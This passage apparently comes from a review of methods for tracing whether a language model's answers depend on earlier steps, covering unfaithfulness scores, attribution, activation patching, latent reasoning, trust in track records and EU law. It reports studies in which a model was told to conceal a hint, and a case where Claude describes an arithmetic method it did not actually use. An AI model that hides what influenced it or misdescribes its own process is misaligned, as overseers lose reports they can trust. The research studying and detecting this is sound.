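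Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measure dependence through the model's own probabilities. A language model first determines which earlier steps are needed to justify each later one. The researchers then compare the probabilities that the tested model gives to the next step when it sees different parts of the chain:

- *D*₂ is the change when the model sees the steps needed for the justification, compared with seeing only the question.
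- *D*₁ is the further change when it also sees all the other earlier steps.

The *unfaithfulness* of the chain is the share of the total change that comes from steps its own logic doesn't call for:

unfaithfulness = *D*₁ / (*D*₁ + *D*₂)

The last step of the workshop chain, for example, needs only the 1,140 from step 2. Suppose the model assigns 95 a probability of 0.2 when given only the question, 0.8 when also given step 2, and 0.9 when given step 1 as well. Using log ratios, *D*₂ is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 and *D*₁ is ln(0.9/0.8) = 0.12, so the unfaithfulness of this step is about 8%. The actual measure compares the probabilities of all possible tokens, not just one answer.

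In one test, Liu and colleagues gave a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters its own earlier answer, said an expert considered it correct, and told the model not to mention this. The unfaithfulness score for the answer step rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on one set of math problems and from 2.9% to 6.2% on another, but the score for the whole chain did not rise. When they secretly gave the model an outline of the solution instead, the score for the whole chain rose, but only by about one percentage point on the math problems.

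Liu and colleagues found no consistent relationship between unfaithfulness and correctness, so a low unfaithfulness score doesn't mean the answer is right. High unfaithfulness in the answer step was associated with greater uncertainty about the answer.

Efficiency, the second dimension in the paper's title, depends on how much of a model's reasoning leads toward the answer. The researchers removed all the steps that didn't lead toward it and had the models answer again. Accuracy changed by no more than half a percentage point in eight of ten combinations of model and question set.

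In a conversation, the result depends on what counts as the question. If the question includes turns 1 and 2, the model always sees the 1,140 in them, so the measure can't detect whether the answer depends on that number. A tester would have to treat the earlier replies as steps in the chain and compare how the model answers with and without them.

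## Tracing the influence inside the model

Editing the 1,140 or a written step shows whether the answer responds to it. Two other kinds of method measure influence more finely. *Context attribution* scores each part of the context by how much the probability of the original answer falls when that part is left out. *Activation patching* changes the numbers the network has computed from the text, without changing the text itself.

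### Scoring each sentence

The term context attribution comes from *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024), which distinguishes sources that caused a statement from sources that merely support it. Only the causal sources matter for our question.

The simplest score is *leave-one-out*. A tester deletes one sentence and calculates the probability that the model now gives to its original answer. The model doesn't have to write a new answer, because it can assign a probability to any text.

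ContextCite instead deletes a random half or so of the sentences and repeats this many times. Let *vᵢ* be 1 if sentence *i* stays and 0 if it goes, and let *p*(*v*) be the resulting probability of the original answer. ContextCite then fits a linear model:

log(*p*(*v*) / (1 − *p*(*v*))) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + … + *w_d v_d*

The weight *wᵢ* is the score of sentence *i*. The left side is the log odds of the answer, which can take any value, unlike a probability, which must stay between 0 and 1. Most statements depend on only a few sentences, so the fitting procedure favors solutions with mostly zero weights. This reduces the number of reruns needed. In one example, 32 reruns were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

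To apply this to the workshop conversation, we can divide the earlier text into two sources. One is the reply in turn 2, which contains the 1,140. The other is everything else, which contains the figures for recomputing it. Suppose the probabilities are as follows:

| Turn 2 reply | Other earlier text | Probability of 95 | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | 0.98 | 3.89 |
| Removed | Kept | 0.95 | 2.94 |
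| Kept | Removed | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| Removed | Removed | 0.02 | −3.89 |

Leave-one-out gives the turn 2 reply a score of only 0.95, the difference between the first two rows, because the model can recompute the total. An ordinary linear fit to all four rows gives each source a score of 3.89, because removing the reply matters much more once the other figures are gone. But neither score shows whether the model divided 1,140 by 12 in the original conversation. A model that recomputes the total whenever it can and uses the 1,140 only as a backup could produce the same four rows.

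Shared support is a known weakness of leave-one-out. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an extreme case in which an AI agent has an exact clone. Removing either changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives neither any credit, although a reasonable method would give them equal shares.

A model's training can hide influence in the same way. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, trained three open models on a set of cybersecurity documents. They then asked questions with six passages, three from those documents and three from documents left out of this training. They used the scores of four attribution methods to guess which passages the model already knew. The best result was 52% correct, compared with 50% by chance. A low score can therefore mean that a passage was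 irrelevant, or that it was relevant but the model did not need it.

### Why attention weights are weak evidence

Attention weights alone do not show whether an earlier token influenced the answer. Checking them is faster than rerunning the model, because the network computes them anyway, but each weight only determines how much of an earlier token's value one attention head adds at one layer. That value may contain nothing relevant to the answer, and later layers may not use what the head has added.

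Information also moves between positions. While processing the question in turn 3, the network may copy the total from turn 2 to the position of the word "boxes". If it then reads the total from there when producing the answer, the attention weights at that step will highlight "boxes" rather than turn 2, where the total came from.

In the ContextCite tests, average attention worked almost as well as ContextCite for Llama-3-8B but poorly for Phi-3-mini. Such averages can fail partly because attention heads have different functions. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) illustrates this with a question about a football player's shortest field goal. One head attended strongly to the three distances mentioned in the answer, while two others attended to seemingly unrelated parts of the article.

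The method, AT2, therefore learns a coefficient for each head from deletion experiments on other examples. It scores a new sentence by multiplying each of the sentence's attention weights by the coefficient of its head and adding the results. AT2 was about as accurate as methods that rerun the model many times for every answer, and it needed several times less computation. But it learns to predict the effect of deleting text, so it has the same difficulty as leave-one-out when the model has a second way to reach 95.

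### Following the influence back through several steps

Attribution can also miss turn 2 if the model writes "1,140 / 12 = 95" in turn 3. To score the 95 alone, ContextCite calculates its probability given the earlier part of the reply. That part already contains the 1,140, so deleting turn 2 barely changes that probability.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, solve this by also measuring how each generated token depends on the generated tokens before it. They convert these influences into shares that add up to 1. Suppose the 95 gets 90% of its influence from the 1,140 in the same reply and 10% from the user's 12, and that this 1,140 gets 80% of its own influence from turn 2. Turn 2 then receives 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the credit for the answer, even though its direct share is zero. If the matrix *A* contains all the direct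 shares, the total influence along all paths is

*A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = *A*(*I* − *A*)⁻¹

where *I* is the identity matrix. On tests with small Llama and Qwen models, this improved the quality of the scores by up to 40% on average. But the shares always add up to 1, so the method traces every answer entirely to the prompt, even one that the model recalled from training.

*Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) applies the same idea across turns. Its program finds the turns that an answer seems to depend on. If one of those turns is an assistant reply, the program repeats the search from that reply until it reaches something the user wrote. In the workshop conversation, it might go from the 95 to the reply in turn 2, then to the 228 and the 5 days, and finally to the 240 parts and the 5%. A single search tends to stop at the nearest reply. In customer service conversations, repeating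 the search raised the share of original sources found from 18% to 87%.

Language models produced the reference answers for this test, although people checked samples of them. GPT-4.1 wrote the assistant's side of the customer service conversations, but the attention weights came from much smaller open models reading the finished text. The result therefore shows where the information behind a statement appears in the conversation, not what GPT-4.1 used. Even if the workshop model had recomputed the total, this search might still produce a clear path through turn 2. Tang and colleagues also warn that a recovered path doesn't prove the answer is true.

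### Copying internal states between runs

Activation patching tests for a cause inside the network. At every layer, the network computes a list of numbers for each token, called its *activations*. To test whether the 95 came from the 1,140, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Run a copy of the conversation in which the total in turn 2 is 1,176, and save the activations at that number's tokens at one layer.
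2. Run the original conversation again, but overwrite the activations at the 1,140 with the saved ones.
3. Check whether the answer changes from 95 to 98, the number of boxes that 1,176 parts would fill.

The text still reads 1,140 throughout. As with the text edit, an answer of 98 would be strong evidence that the network divides the total at this position by 12. An answer of 95 would be less conclusive, because the network could have recovered the correct total from the user's figures.

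Patching lets the researcher intervene on the same computation that led to the 95, whereas rerunning an edited conversation produces a new reply that may reach its answer differently. The same text always produces the same activations, so the researcher can keep the original reply up to the answer and patch the activations it produces.

The effect of a patch depends on the layer. In the first layers, the activations represent little more than the token itself, so patching them is almost the same as editing the text. By the last layers, the activations of later tokens may already contain information about the original number, which the patch would not remove.

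#### Invented names and predicted answers

In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) used this method on the steps that two small Qwen3 models wrote before their answers. Each problem was a list of facts about invented names, in the form "The r of X is Y", followed by a question that required a chain of 2 to 6 lookups. The model had to write down the result of every lookup.

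For each step, the researchers prepared a version of the problem with one fact changed, so that the step led to a different name. The original list already contained the facts needed to continue from that name, so they knew in advance what the final answer should be if the model used the patched step. They also edited the same steps in the text for comparison. They included only problems that the model had solved correctly in the required format. For the larger model, Qwen3-4B, the results were as follows:

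| Intervention | Answer changed to the predicted one |
|---|---|
| Edit the written step | 88.2% |
| Patch the written step at layer 8 | 76.9% |
| Patch the original fact in the prompt | 83% |
| Put the same patch at a random position | 11.3% |
| Patch after the model has given its answer | 0% |

Patching the original fact was meant to show the largest effect expected, and patching the written step had nearly as large an effect. Patching a random position shows how often the predicted answer appears for other reasons. In another control, the researchers patched in a name from a different problem. The model answered with that name in only 1 to 15% of cases, so the patches didn't simply make the model output whatever name they contained.

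Qwen3-4B probably used most of its written steps. After a step was patched, the model could have looked up the right name again in the original facts, which were still in the prompt, but it usually didn't.

Text editing produced the predicted answer more often than patching. In 111 cases only the text edit worked, and in 14 only the patch did. The difference between the two rates was 20.2 percentage points for problems with 2 lookups and 6.6 points for those with 6. The patching rate stayed between 75 and 79%, so the difference shrank mainly because text edits became less effective on longer problems.

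Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much the steps matter, especially on easy problems. This is plausible because a model may follow an edited step even if it would not have relied on the original. But patching may understate their importance. A patch at layer 8 leaves the earlier layers unchanged, so some information about the original name can still reach later tokens through those layers. The patch was also incomplete when the two names had different numbers of tokens.

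The smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, relied less on its written steps as the problems got longer. Patching produced the predicted answer in 68.4% of cases with 2 lookups and 29.7% with 6. Text editing gave rates 9 to 19 percentage points higher. The smaller model solved 120 of the 250 problems in the required format and the larger one solved 224, so the two sets of results cover different problems.

Both models are tiny by current standards, and looking up invented names is much simpler than most reasoning. In the workshop conversation, a model can redo the arithmetic without looking anything up, so it may depend less on what it has written.

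#### A different result for the same model

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, found almost no such dependence in several models, including Qwen3-4B. They replaced the activations at the reasoning text with those from a prompt without reasoning and measured how far the log probability of the answer fell. They then did the same at randomly chosen positions outside the reasoning. Their index compares the two drops:

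index = (drop for reasoning − drop for control) / (drop for reasoning + drop for control)

Negative and very unstable values were set to 0. Averaged over all layers, the index did not exceed 0.123 for any of the eleven models. For Qwen3-4B it was 0.0000, with no measurable effect at any layer.

This result is compatible with the 76.9%, because the experiments differ in almost every respect. This experiment used only 20 prompts, which contained facts and steps from a data set rather than steps the model had written. The index is also 0 whenever patching the control positions lowers the probability as much as patching the reasoning does, even if both drops are large. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues point out that a low value at one layer doesn't prove that the model didn't use the text, since it may have moved the information to other positions at an earlier layer.

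They also report values near zero on questions about common misconceptions, but the only "reasoning" in those prompts was the phrase "Let's think step by step". On 20 school math problems with written solutions, the index for DialoGPT-large, an old chatbot model, ranged from 0 to 0.868. Problems that needed more calculation tended to have higher values.

Finding a concept inside the network doesn't show that the model used it. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal concepts active when a model answered directly with those active when it answered after written reasoning. The overlap was usually high. But on average, cases with above-average overlap were only 8% more likely than others to show a large effect when the researchers removed the shared concepts. Likewise, a researcher who finds a representation of 1,140 inside the workshop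 model would have to change it to learn whether it affects the answer.

### Answers worked out without written steps

A model that replies only "95" may still have calculated the answer in several steps internally, which researchers call *latent reasoning*.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one part of the network estimates the approximate size of the sum while another works out its last digit, and together they produce 95. If someone asks Claude how it got the answer, it describes the method taught in school, adding the last digits and carrying the 1, which gives the same answer. A grader would approve that explanation, although it isn't how the network did the sum.

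Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe the method behind this result, *circuit tracing*, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They approximate the network with a second one whose parts, called features, often correspond to recognizable concepts. A graph of the connections between active features suggests how the model reached its answer. They test this explanation by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model.

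Claude completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, Claude answered "Sacramento", so the intermediate step affected the answer. The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so a model can use two routes to the same answer at once.

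Shortcuts make latent reasoning hard to measure from answers alone. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues use questions such as which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "United States" only because it has often seen Johansson's name with that country. They therefore exclude questions whose starting name, such as Johansson's, might have appeared with the answer in training.

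The evidence on how well models can do this is mixed:

- *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts. They failed to combine two invented facts without writing, but could combine an invented fact with a real one.
- In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of questions that required two facts and 34% of those that required three. Claude Opus 4 managed 31% and 7%.
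- *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models trained from scratch. Only the largest, with 8 billion parameters, reached about 50% on a two-step task, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text came first.

The questions Gemini answered rely on facts learned in training, while the workshop figures are in the conversation, but its results still suggest that a strong model could recompute a total without writing anything down. In *Physics of Language Models*, the facts were in the prompt, and the effect of the unrelated text is a reason not to assume that a model reasons internally as well in a long conversation as after a short question.

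### Who can use these methods

Patching requires access to the model's activations, so people who run an open model and developers of a commercial one can use it, but users of a commercial service can't. AT2 and the attention-based versions of Tokengeist need the model's attention weights, which are also internal.

Deletion-based attribution needs only the probability of the original answer for each shortened context. If a service doesn't provide probabilities, a tester can run each version many times and count how often the answer is 95. With 32 versions and 50 runs of each, this takes 1,600 requests, and each frequency has a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points. If the context includes hidden reasoning, the tester can't delete individual sentences from that reasoning.

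Other difficulties remain even with access. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and Anthropic reported that understanding one graph took a few hours, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. A conversation can be thousands of times longer and repeat the same result in many places. If ten earlier passages contain the 1,140, patching one of them may change nothing because the network can still get the number from the others. Those ten passages can be patched in 1,023 different combinations. No study discussed here has shown that attribution or patching can confirm that a particular answer in a long conversation was derived from earlier passages.

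## Whether trust requires a traceable derivation

Few users will rerun a conversation hundreds of times, or look inside the model, to learn whether the 95 came from the 1,140. Whether they need to know depends on what it takes to trust an answer. An answer is *traceable* if someone else can check which earlier facts and steps it depended on. A simple argument connects this to trust:

1. Trusting an answer means relying on it beyond the cases that someone has already checked.
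2. A lucky method fails in new cases.
3. Correct answers alone do not exclude a lucky method.
4. A traceable derivation helps to exclude it.

If these premises hold, traceability supports trust. It doesn't follow that trust requires traceability, because a good track record or a direct check of the answer might rule out luck just as well.

### Testing the premises

The first premise applies even to a user who needs the number of boxes only once. They might object that they are relying on a single answer and not on a method, but the 95 is itself a new case until they check it, and after that they no longer need to trust the model.

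The second premise is too strong. A workshop that changes only its working week would never notice that the model subtracts days from boxes. The model that takes off the 5% twice and shrinks the boxes to match always gives the correct answer, so its unsound method doesn't harm a user who only wants correct numbers.

The third premise is true, but a long series of correct answers to varied questions makes frequent failures unlikely, which is enough to trust the model for many purposes.

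The fourth premise combines a reason to accept this answer with a reason to rely on the model again. A user who has checked both the 1,140 and the division by 12 knows that 95 is correct, even if the model guessed it. The user needs to trace the derivation only to judge whether to rely on the model for the next question. If the model divided, it will probably also get the answer right for boxes of 15, but if it guessed, it may not.

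### The case for relying on a track record

People use calculators without knowing how they work, and doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before researchers discovered in 1971 how it relieves pain. *Reliabilism*, a philosophical view whose best-known form Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, explains why this can be reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) describes it as the view that a belief is justified if the process that caused it produces mostly true beliefs. Good eyesight and memory meet this standard, unlike wishful thinking and guesswork.

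Goldman has a separate rule for inferences. Even perfect reasoning can lead from a false premise to a false conclusion, so an inference only has to be *conditionally reliable*, meaning it usually leads from true premises to true conclusions. Its conclusion is then justified if the premises are. Dividing by 12 is conditionally reliable, so whether the 95 is justified depends on whether the 1,140 is. On this view, an answer's history matters, but nobody has to be able to trace it.

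Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, applied the idea to computer simulations, which are often too complex for anyone to follow. They call their view *computational reliabilism* and name four sources of reliability: verification and validation, tests of robustness, a history of successful and unsuccessful use, and expert knowledge.

*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the view to machine learning. It argues that a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it, meaning one whose outputs are true most of the time. Nobody has to trace how the algorithm reached that particular output. The evidence for reliability can be technical, such as error rates on test data, or it can come from how well the algorithm fits established science or from researchers who debate and replicate its results.

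Durán also argues that knowing this path may not help. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network to sort ID photos into criminals and non-criminals, and reported about 95% accuracy. Knowing which facial features the network used would explain how it classified a photo, but would give no reason to believe that faces reveal criminality. Similarly, if a model subtracts 5 days from 100 boxes, a perfect trace would show how it reached 95 but wouldn't make the method any better.

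The face classifier also illustrates why computational reliabilism requires more than a high score. Durán says reliability is "not merely a matter of track record" but of an algorithm's tendency to be right across an appropriate range of cases. The classifier fails this standard because it has no basis in what researchers know about crime.

*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) says that reliability provides "defeasible reasons" for using an output, meaning reasons that further evidence can overturn. Such reasons seem sufficient for a question as easy as the one about boxes. If a model has answered thousands of similar questions correctly, a user has good reason to accept its answer of 95 without asking where it came from.

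### Where a track record is not enough

#### Changed circumstances

A system can be reliable in one place and not in another. Durán's example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. It was successful in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local doctors' best diagnosis.

A chat model's circumstances can change within a day, because the developer may release a new version, the conversation may get longer, or the system may stop keeping earlier reasoning. As with luck, whether a method counts as reliable also depends on how broadly one describes it. Conee and Feldman treat this as a problem for reliabilism in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises a similar question about time, using the example of weather forecasts, which have improved, so how reliable they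 are depends on which years one counts.

If a model reuses its earlier totals, its success in conversations without errors is a poor guide to what it will do after a mistake. Knowing how the model works therefore helps a reliabilist choose which track record to judge it by. Tracing a sample of answers can support that judgment, even if nobody traces the answer in question.

#### Rare and costly errors

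Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine whose software faults led to overdoses. Durán attributes the failure partly to insufficient testing, which missed critical bugs, and partly to cryptic error messages and the lack of backup safety mechanisms.

The more an error costs, the longer a track record has to be. Suppose a wrong answer costs €1 million. A run of 300 correct answers shows with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 1%, and a 1% rate would mean an average loss of €10,000 per answer. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million correct answers in a row.

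Someone who sees the model subtract a number of days from a number of boxes can reject its method after one answer. But a trace of one good run does not reveal a fault that occurs only under other conditions. When errors could do serious harm, either a track record or a trace alone is weak evidence that the model can be trusted.

#### Answers that become premises

In a conversation, a model's later answers build on its earlier ones. Suppose each turn has a 99% probability of being correct, and every mistake carries forward. A result that depends on 50 such turns then has a probability of 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, of being correct, even though the model would score 99% on a test with separate questions.

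Models may also give a stated result more weight than the steps behind it. In one experiment, *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) gave a model solutions with correct steps and varied the final line. When that line stated the correct answer, the model was right 97% of the time. When it stated a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 28%, and the model repeated the wrong answer in 63% of 500 trials. With no final line, the model was right 58% of the time, so it could often have worked out the answer from the steps. The experiment did not involve several turns, but a wrong total at the end of turn 2 could have the same effect.

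Goldman's rule correctly implies that if the model divides a mistaken total from turn 2 by 12, the result is not justified, because the total wasn't justified either. But a user who discovers the mistake must trace how the later answers were derived to find out which ones depend on it.

#### Learning the track record

A track record can guide people only if they know it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss five questions with a language model. Each question had two possible answers, and people in a preliminary test had answered only 47% correctly. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers then measured how much participants relied on it in the fifth.

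When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they relied on the consistently helpful model 67% of the time and the consistently unhelpful one 21%. Without this feedback, the helpful model persuaded them 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%. Users who never learn whether the workshop filled 95 boxes are like the participants who got no feedback.

Asking a model to confirm its answers doesn't establish that it is reliable. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel describes a driver, Roxanne, who believes whatever her fuel gauge shows. Each time it shows "full", she concludes that the tank is full and that the gauge was right. After many readings, she decides that the gauge is reliable without ever having checked the tank. A user makes the same mistake by asking "Are you sure?" and counting the answer as correct whenever the model says yes.

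### Answers that can be checked directly

If people can check the answer itself, they don't need to know how the model found it. The clearest examples are proofs in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude. The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code. There was no paper for people to read because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The next day, the communities of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified that the code proves the hypothesis.

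Their checks correspond to four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted a week earlier:

- Does the formal statement match the informal one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove the stated theorem?
- Does it rely on a bug in Lean's kernel, the part of the program that checks proofs?

None of these questions is about how Claude found the proof. The theorem would be just as certain if Claude had tried thousands of bad ideas first or found a crucial step by luck. The code is a derivation, because every step follows from earlier ones, but it isn't a record of how the model found them. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out, about another result, that anyone can run such a check, so nobody has to take the company's word for the mathematics.

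A computer check of a proof covers only the statement checked. In December 2026, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, with two proofs. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, notes that Lean has checked the one that uses "monopoles". Lean had not yet checked the other, which uses "lasagna modules", a tool that Morrison helped to develop. Morrison jokes that "maybe it is nonsense". Even if it were, the conclusion would still be true, just as 95 is correct whether or not it makes sense to subtract days from boxes. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) adds that the checked proof concerns one counterexample, while the six accompanying papers make broader claims, including that infinitely many exist.

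A readable derivation lets readers look for errors. On the day of Alpöge's release, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by Alessandro Masullo. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it. Readers can also learn from a derivation they understand, whereas the checks on the Lean code, according to Torres, establish that the code proves the statement but don't explain the proof.

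#### Questions without such a check

Buzzard's first question needs human judgment, because a computer can't determine whether a formal statement matches what people meant. In the workshop conversation, a calculator can confirm that 240 × 5 × 0.95 / 12 = 95, but not that 5% of the parts are defective or that the user meant this week rather than an average week.

Many other questions have no formal statement, such as which treatment suits a patient or whether a summary of a meeting is fair. A forecast can be checked only after the event, when it may be too late to act differently. Some answers, such as a count of all the complaints in 10,000 letters, take as much work to check as to produce. In these cases, people have to rely on the model's track record, the reasons they can see, or both.

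### Whether explanations help people judge answers

Tracing is useful to a reader only if it helps them tell right answers from wrong ones, and research on written explanations gives reason to doubt that it does. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people agree with an AI's recommendations more often, whether or not the recommendations were correct, according to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026).

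Three newer experiments tested explanations written by language models:

- Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions with two possible answers. The model's answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.
- Palod and colleagues had high school graduates judge answers to advanced science and math problems, with 25 people in each condition. Half of the answers were wrong.
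- Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with 20 people in each condition. The AI was right on 60% of the questions.

The table shows how often people ended up with the right answer or, in the experiment by Palod and colleagues, correctly judged the AI's answer.

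| Experiment | What people saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| | Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| | Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| | Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |
| Palod and colleagues | Answer only | 60.4% | 45.8% |
| | Answer and the model's reasoning | 75.0% | 46.0% |
| | Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 42.0% |
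| | Answer and arguments for and against | 67.7% | 53.1% |
| Cohen and colleagues | Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| | Answer and explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations raised people's accuracy by 11 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. At these rates, explanations improve overall accuracy if the AI is right more than about 30% of the time. Explanations alone are better than sources alone only if the AI is right more than about 75% of the time. These thresholds may be quite different for other questions, because the researchers chose ones that most people get wrong. Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one.

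In Palod and colleagues' study, seeing the model's reasoning made people accept more right answers, but they accepted wrong answers about as often as before (54.0% compared with 54.2%). One-sided arguments made people accept more of both. These results only partly support the study's conclusion that reasoning traces made people accept answers regardless of whether they were correct. Each figure for wrong answers comes from only about 100 judgments, so differences of 4 to 7 points could be due to chance.

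Palod and colleagues also asked people whether the explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said it did for 83% of the one-sided arguments but only 56.5% of the model's own reasoning, even though a different model had written those arguments after the answer was finished. Readers evidently have trouble telling whether an explanation is the real derivation.

The LSAT result is the best evidence that explanations can help, since people did much better with them whether the AI was right or wrong. They still left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected. The benefit also depended on the task. When Cohen and colleagues used visual puzzles, explanations did not significantly improve performance over the AI's answer alone. In a separate test with such puzzles, explanations raised people's confidence but not their accuracy.

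#### Explanations that allow a check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) explains such mixed results by arguing that an explanation helps people decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. Suppose an AI says that there is a path through a maze. Finding the path may take a long time, but if the AI draws it, anyone can quickly check that it doesn't cross a wall. But if an AI predicts whether someone will commit another crime, a list of the factors that most influenced the prediction does not let a judge verify it.

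They compiled 29 comparisons from earlier studies and asked whether people and AI together did better than either alone. The combination did better in all five comparisons where, in their view, the explanation allowed verification. It didn't do better in 21 of the other 24, and in the remaining three the AI's answers and confidence scores were enough without an explanation.

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification. They classified the explanations for the logic questions in the 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues as not allowing it. Cohen and colleagues later found a clear benefit on LSAT questions. Their expert-written explanations came from the same study. Either newer models write explanations that are easier to check, or it is hard to tell in advance which explanations allow verification.

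Fok and Weld consider an explanation's faithfulness to the model's process "largely irrelevant" to decisions about individual answers. The workshop example fits this view because a valid calculation establishes the 95 whether or not the model used it. But in everyday conversations, people often get little they can check. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation. The assistant appealed to research, experts or another outside authority in 31.9% of them, but gave a web address in only 1.33%. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7%, though some may have checked elsewhere without mentioning it.

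None of these experiments gave people evidence of what an answer depended on, such as the results of repeatedly changing the total in turn 2. They show that text resembling a derivation is not enough for well-placed trust, but not whether evidence from an intervention test would work better.

### What different people need to trace

A user who corrects a premise needs to know which results to replace. If the defect rate is really 10%, the 228, the 1,140 and the 95 must become 216, 1,080 and 90, while the box size and the number of working days stay the same. The user can work this out from how the results logically depend on one another. How the model reached 95 no longer matters, because the user will discard that answer, but it does matter whether the new answer still relies on the old total.

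An auditor investigating why an assistant keeps giving wrong box counts needs to know the actual cause, because misreading box sizes and carrying forward wrong totals require different fixes. A plausible explanation written afterward could be wrong. The auditor can test both possible causes by editing many conversations and rerunning them, without tracing every answer. Fok and Weld accept that explanations that reveal a model's process may be useful for this kind of work, even if they don't help people judge individual answers.

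A person who contests a decision has different needs. Suppose a bank refuses the workshop owner a personal loan, partly because a model estimated that the workshop fills only 90 boxes a week. The owner needs to know that the estimate assumed a defect rate of 10% to show that the rate is actually 5%. They also need to know whether the bank would have approved the loan at 95 boxes, because if not, the correction won't help. Rerunning the model with the right figure could partly answer this. But if a bank employee made the final decision, the employee's reasons also matter, and a trace of the model won't contain them.

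### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act covers some of these needs, mainly for *high-risk* systems. These include systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals, select job applicants or grade students, but an ordinary conversation about boxes would not qualify. The Act, as adopted in 2024, separates three kinds of duty:

| Duty | Article | What it requires for high-risk systems |
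|---|---|---|
| Record-keeping | 12, 19 and 26 | The system must be able to record events automatically, and the companies that supply or use it must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months |
| Transparency | 13 | Organizations that use the system must be able to interpret its output and use it appropriately |
| Explanation | 86 | People significantly affected by certain decisions can ask for the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |

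Under the right to an explanation, the *deployer*, the organization that uses the system (in the example, the bank), must provide the explanation. The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It does not expressly require the deployer to reconstruct how the model computed its output.

Article 50, a separate transparency rule, covers disclosure. For example, companies must make sure people know when they are talking to an AI and must mark AI-generated content. The rule does not cover how a model reached an answer.

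Most of the high-risk duties do not apply yet because an amending regulation postponed them. The regulation entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The duties of suppliers and deployers will now apply from December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as one that assesses credit, and from August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products (Data Protection Report, 2026). Some duties to mark AI-generated content have applied to older systems since December 2, 2026, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

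The date when people can first use the right to an explanation is less clear, because Article 86 is in a different chapter from the other high-risk duties. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* says that the general starting date of August 2, 2026 still applies and that the amendment postpones only individual duties and certain categories of system. Someone who asks a bank for an explanation before December 2027 may therefore have to argue that the right already applies.

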